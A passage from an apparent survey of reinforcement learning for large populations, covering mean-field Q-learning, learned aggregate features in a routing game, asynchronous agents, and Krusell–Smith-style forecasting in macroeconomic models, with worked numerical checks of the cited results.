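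A few thousand iterations take a few million time steps, which is a lot of data for learning two numbers. Arabneydi and colleagues argue that in large problems, learning the strategy directly is more efficient than learning a model. In this small problem, estimating the model would probably be much faster. An agent could fit A and B by regression on its own states and actions if it added random disturbances to its actions. Without them, the action would be a fixed multiple of the state, and the agent could estimate only A + BL. If the disturbances were as large as the noise, 10,000 steps would be enough to estimate both coefficients to within about 0.01.

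The paper also only sketches the version without sharing, in which the mean-field estimate replaces the average. When all means are zero, only the gain on an agent's own state matters, and policy gradient could still learn it if the team's cost were available during training. With ten equally weighted users, the learned gain would approach −0.675, the best gain without sharing, instead of the mean-field strategy's −0.618, because the cost of a real population reflects its finite size.

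### Learning with a simulated infinite population

Carmona and Laurière apply Q-learning to an infinite population by rounding its distribution to a grid. They prove that the error in the learned values is at most ε plus a constant times the grid spacing. More training reduces ε but not the second term.

In their cybersecurity example, computers have four possible states and the grid has a spacing of 1/30, which gives 5,456 distributions. With 16 laws that do not randomise, the table has 87,296 entries. Allowing randomised laws with probabilities in steps of 0.1 would increase it to about 80 million. The theorem requires far more updates than the table has entries, exceeding $10^{21}$ here even without its constants.

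In practice, three training schemes bring the population to nearly the same long-run distribution, which is close to a benchmark computed from the known model. One scheme learns only from simulated trajectories, without visiting every entry in turn. However, the test is fairly easy because the discount factor is 0.25 per step, so costs more than a few steps ahead hardly matter.

Neural networks can replace the table. One network maps the distribution to a local law, and another estimates its cost. In the cybersecurity example, this gives paths closer to the benchmark because there is no grid. Carmona and Laurière also use the networks for a population that tries to match a target distribution on a line of 11 positions. The agents have no individual noise, so those in the same position would always move together unless the law randomised. The final distribution is very close to the target,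 though slightly less so when common shocks shift the whole population.

In these experiments, the learner observes the exact distribution of an infinite population. Carmona and Laurière note that a real planner would more likely see the distribution of finitely many agents, and they leave Q-learning with finitely many agents for future work. For the linear model, they show that policy gradient with a finite simulated population can learn gains that are approximately optimal for an infinite population.

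### Learning what to average

When there are many local states, the whole distribution may be too large to learn from, although much of it is often irrelevant. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, assume that rewards and transitions depend only on a short list of averages,

$$m = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x,u)\big],$$

where the function f is unknown. They learn f, the rewards and the transitions from past records of self-interested agents. Each of N records follows one agent and includes, at every step, the states and actions of K other agents drawn at random. The resulting policy uses only an agent's own state and the time step. Unlike the warehouse dispatcher, which samples robots whenever it acts, these agents need samples only in training.

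Under the learned policy, the most an agent could gain by deviating is bounded by a term of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, plus any optimisation error. The first two terms also depend on how well the records cover a near-equilibrium policy and the deviations from it. The $1/\sqrt{K}$ term remains even with unlimited records, because the rewards depend on the true averages and the learner has only sample averages.

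For example, suppose the reward equals the share m, m varies across records with variance 0.01, and one agent's state has variance 0.16. With K = 16, the sample average has an error variance of 0.01, so half of its variation is noise. Regressing rewards on sample averages then gives a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, and adding records does not correct it. With K = 1,024, the slope is 0.98. The flatter slope is correct for predicting rewards from small samples, but planning needs the slope of 1 because it uses the exact averages that a policy would produce.

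Makkar and colleagues test the idea in a routing game. Agents travel from one of five origins to one of five destinations through two layers of four nodes each. There are 400 combinations of trip and route, but travel times depend only on the traffic on 56 links. The experiment compares models that have the same number of parameters but receive different information about the population.

With 200,000 records and K = 1,024, models given the true link loads predict rewards best, followed by the model that learns its own averages. A model that first averages the raw descriptions of the agents' routes does worse, because averaging discards information about which features occur together. For example, if half the agents start at A and half at B, and half pass through each of two nodes, the raw averages cannot be used to determine which node the agents from each origin pass through. A model without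 information about the population does worst. The policies derived from the models rank in the same order by how much an agent could gain by deviating.

A model that receives all 400 frequencies also does worse on average than the learned representation, although the link loads are simple sums of these frequencies. Makkar and colleagues caution that a different design or longer training could change this result. The game lasts one step, so the experiment does not test learning of transitions. It also does not test their full algorithm, which takes too much computation to run.

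### Agents that act at different times

Many learning methods summarise the population by its average action, which is undefined if some agents do not act. Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, uses the distribution of states instead, since every agent always has a state. If B of the n agents act at each step, the forecast becomes

$$m_{t+1} = \frac{B}{n}F_1(m_t) + \Big(1-\frac{B}{n}\Big)F_0(m_t),$$

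where $F_1$ is the recursion for agents who act and $F_0$ is the one for agents who wait.

This explains why timing mattered in the earlier example, where agents adopt the opposite of the majority opinion and the slope at the even split is −1.5. If half the agents act at each step and the others keep their opinions, the slope becomes 0.5 × (−1.5) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.25, and the even split is stable. It is stable whenever fewer than 80 percent act at each step.

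Yang proves that if the agents' transitions satisfy a condition that keeps errors from growing, an agent in equilibrium can gain at most $C/\sqrt n$ by deviating, where $n$ is the number of agents. This bound holds however many agents act at each step, but $C$ depends on the number of steps. If agents act one at a time, giving each of them a single turn takes $n$ steps, so $C$ may grow with $n$.

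In the first experiment, 100 agents each choose one of five resources, which are worth less when more agents use them. Yang varies the number who choose at once from 1 to 100. The average reward under the learned policy stays between 1.109 and 1.158. Agents who pick whichever resource is best at the moment get 1.107 when they choose one at a time, but only 0.5 when they all choose at once and crowd onto the same resource.

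The learned policy's stable reward does not show that the policy has reached an equilibrium. If rewards depend on the final shares, as the reported figures imply, the equilibrium for self-interested agents in a large population is a 62.5 to 37.5 percent split between the two most valuable resources, which gives each agent 1.109. The highest possible average is 1.170, so the learned policy's reward of 1.158 is closer to the team's optimum than to the equilibrium.

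The forecast's error does fall as expected, from 0.019 with 50 agents to 0.003 with 2,000, in line with $1/\sqrt n$. In a second experiment, agents repeatedly join queues at servers that slow down sharply when overloaded. With 50 agents, the learned policy earns 8.29 per agent, compared with 6.38 for the short-sighted rule.

The agents in Yang's method observe the distribution during both training and execution. Yang leaves estimating it from local information to future work.

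### How households forecast the economy

Economists face a similar problem when they model an economy with many different households. To decide how much to save, a household needs to predict wages and interest rates, which depend on households' total capital. Next year's total depends on how much each household saves, and therefore on the whole distribution of wealth. Economy-wide shocks to productivity keep changing this distribution.

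Per Krusell and Anthony Smith proposed a simplification in 1998. As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains, households in their model keep track of only a few moments of the wealth distribution, such as its mean. They forecast average capital K with a fitted law of motion, typically

$$\log K_{t+1} = a_z + b_z\log K_t,$$

with separate coefficients for each state z of the economy, such as a boom or a recession. The economist guesses the coefficients, solves one household's saving problem, simulates many households, and fits the rule to the simulated capital. These steps repeat until the fitted coefficients match the guess. This is a search for a consistent forecast, like the one in a mean-field game, but the result is a rule that reacts to the current average instead of a fixed path.

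The mean alone can be enough because of how households save. If everyone saved the same fraction of wealth, next year's mean would depend only on this year's. Inequality matters when the fraction varies, for example if each household keeps 96 percent of its wealth above 1 and none of the rest. If everyone has 10, next year's mean is 8.64. If half have 20 and half have nothing, the current mean is still 10, but next year's is 9.12.

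A close fit shows that the rule predicts the next step well in the simulated economy when it starts from the actual current mean, but the rule may still become inaccurate over many steps if the mean is not observed again. Suppose capital typically varies by 3 percent, and the rule's predictions are 0.1 percent too low for a long time because inequality is slowly changing. The rule still explains about 99.9 percent of the variance, but if $b_z$ is 0.96, a forecast that builds on its own earlier predictions is 2.2 percent too low after 50 steps. A better test for agents that do not share information is to run the rule from the starting mean, supply only the common shocks, and compare the whole path with the simulation.

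A close fit is also little evidence of how accurate the rule would be in situations that the simulation did not cover, such as a new tax that changes how households save. The simulated households already use the rule, so the fit confirms that their forecasts are consistent with their behaviour, but another equilibrium with a different rule could still exist.

### Conditioning on prices or on memory

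Prices can provide information about the aggregate without anyone having to collect it. In the earlier production model, where the price is 10 minus average output, a firm that sees a price of 4 knows that average output is 6. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025) applies this idea to households, which know their own budgets and income risks and base their decisions on their own state, the common shock and current prices. During training, a simulation tracks the full wealth distribution to compute the prices, which households take as given. Once trained, households don't need the distribution to make decisions.

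According to Rawat, this method solves Krusell and Smith's model in about 55 seconds on one graphics processor, and the results match a benchmark in which households have rational expectations. Letting households also use past prices hardly changes the solution, which suggests that current prices contain most of the relevant information in the models tested, though this may not hold in other economies. The method finds the best strategy among those that use prices, and a household that knew the distribution might still do better.

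When current observations are less informative, agents can use memory. Rawat describes recurrent structural policy gradient, a 2026 method by Wibault and colleagues in which a neural network summarises the history of public observations, such as prices. During training, a known model of individual behaviour is used to update the distribution, as in the mean-field recursion, while the common shocks come from simulation.

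Rawat compares versions with and without memory in a game on a line of 99 positions. Agents see their own position and the population's average position, but not the common shock or the time. The most an agent could gain by deviating is about 60 with memory and 87 without it. But the expected return is lower with memory, at −1,187 versus −1,021, so being closer to equilibrium does not make the agents better off. The two versions also use different learning rates, so memory may not account for the whole difference. Part of its benefit could come from helping agents infer the time, since the shock's effect changes direction during the game, and giving them a clock would be a simpler way to provide that information.
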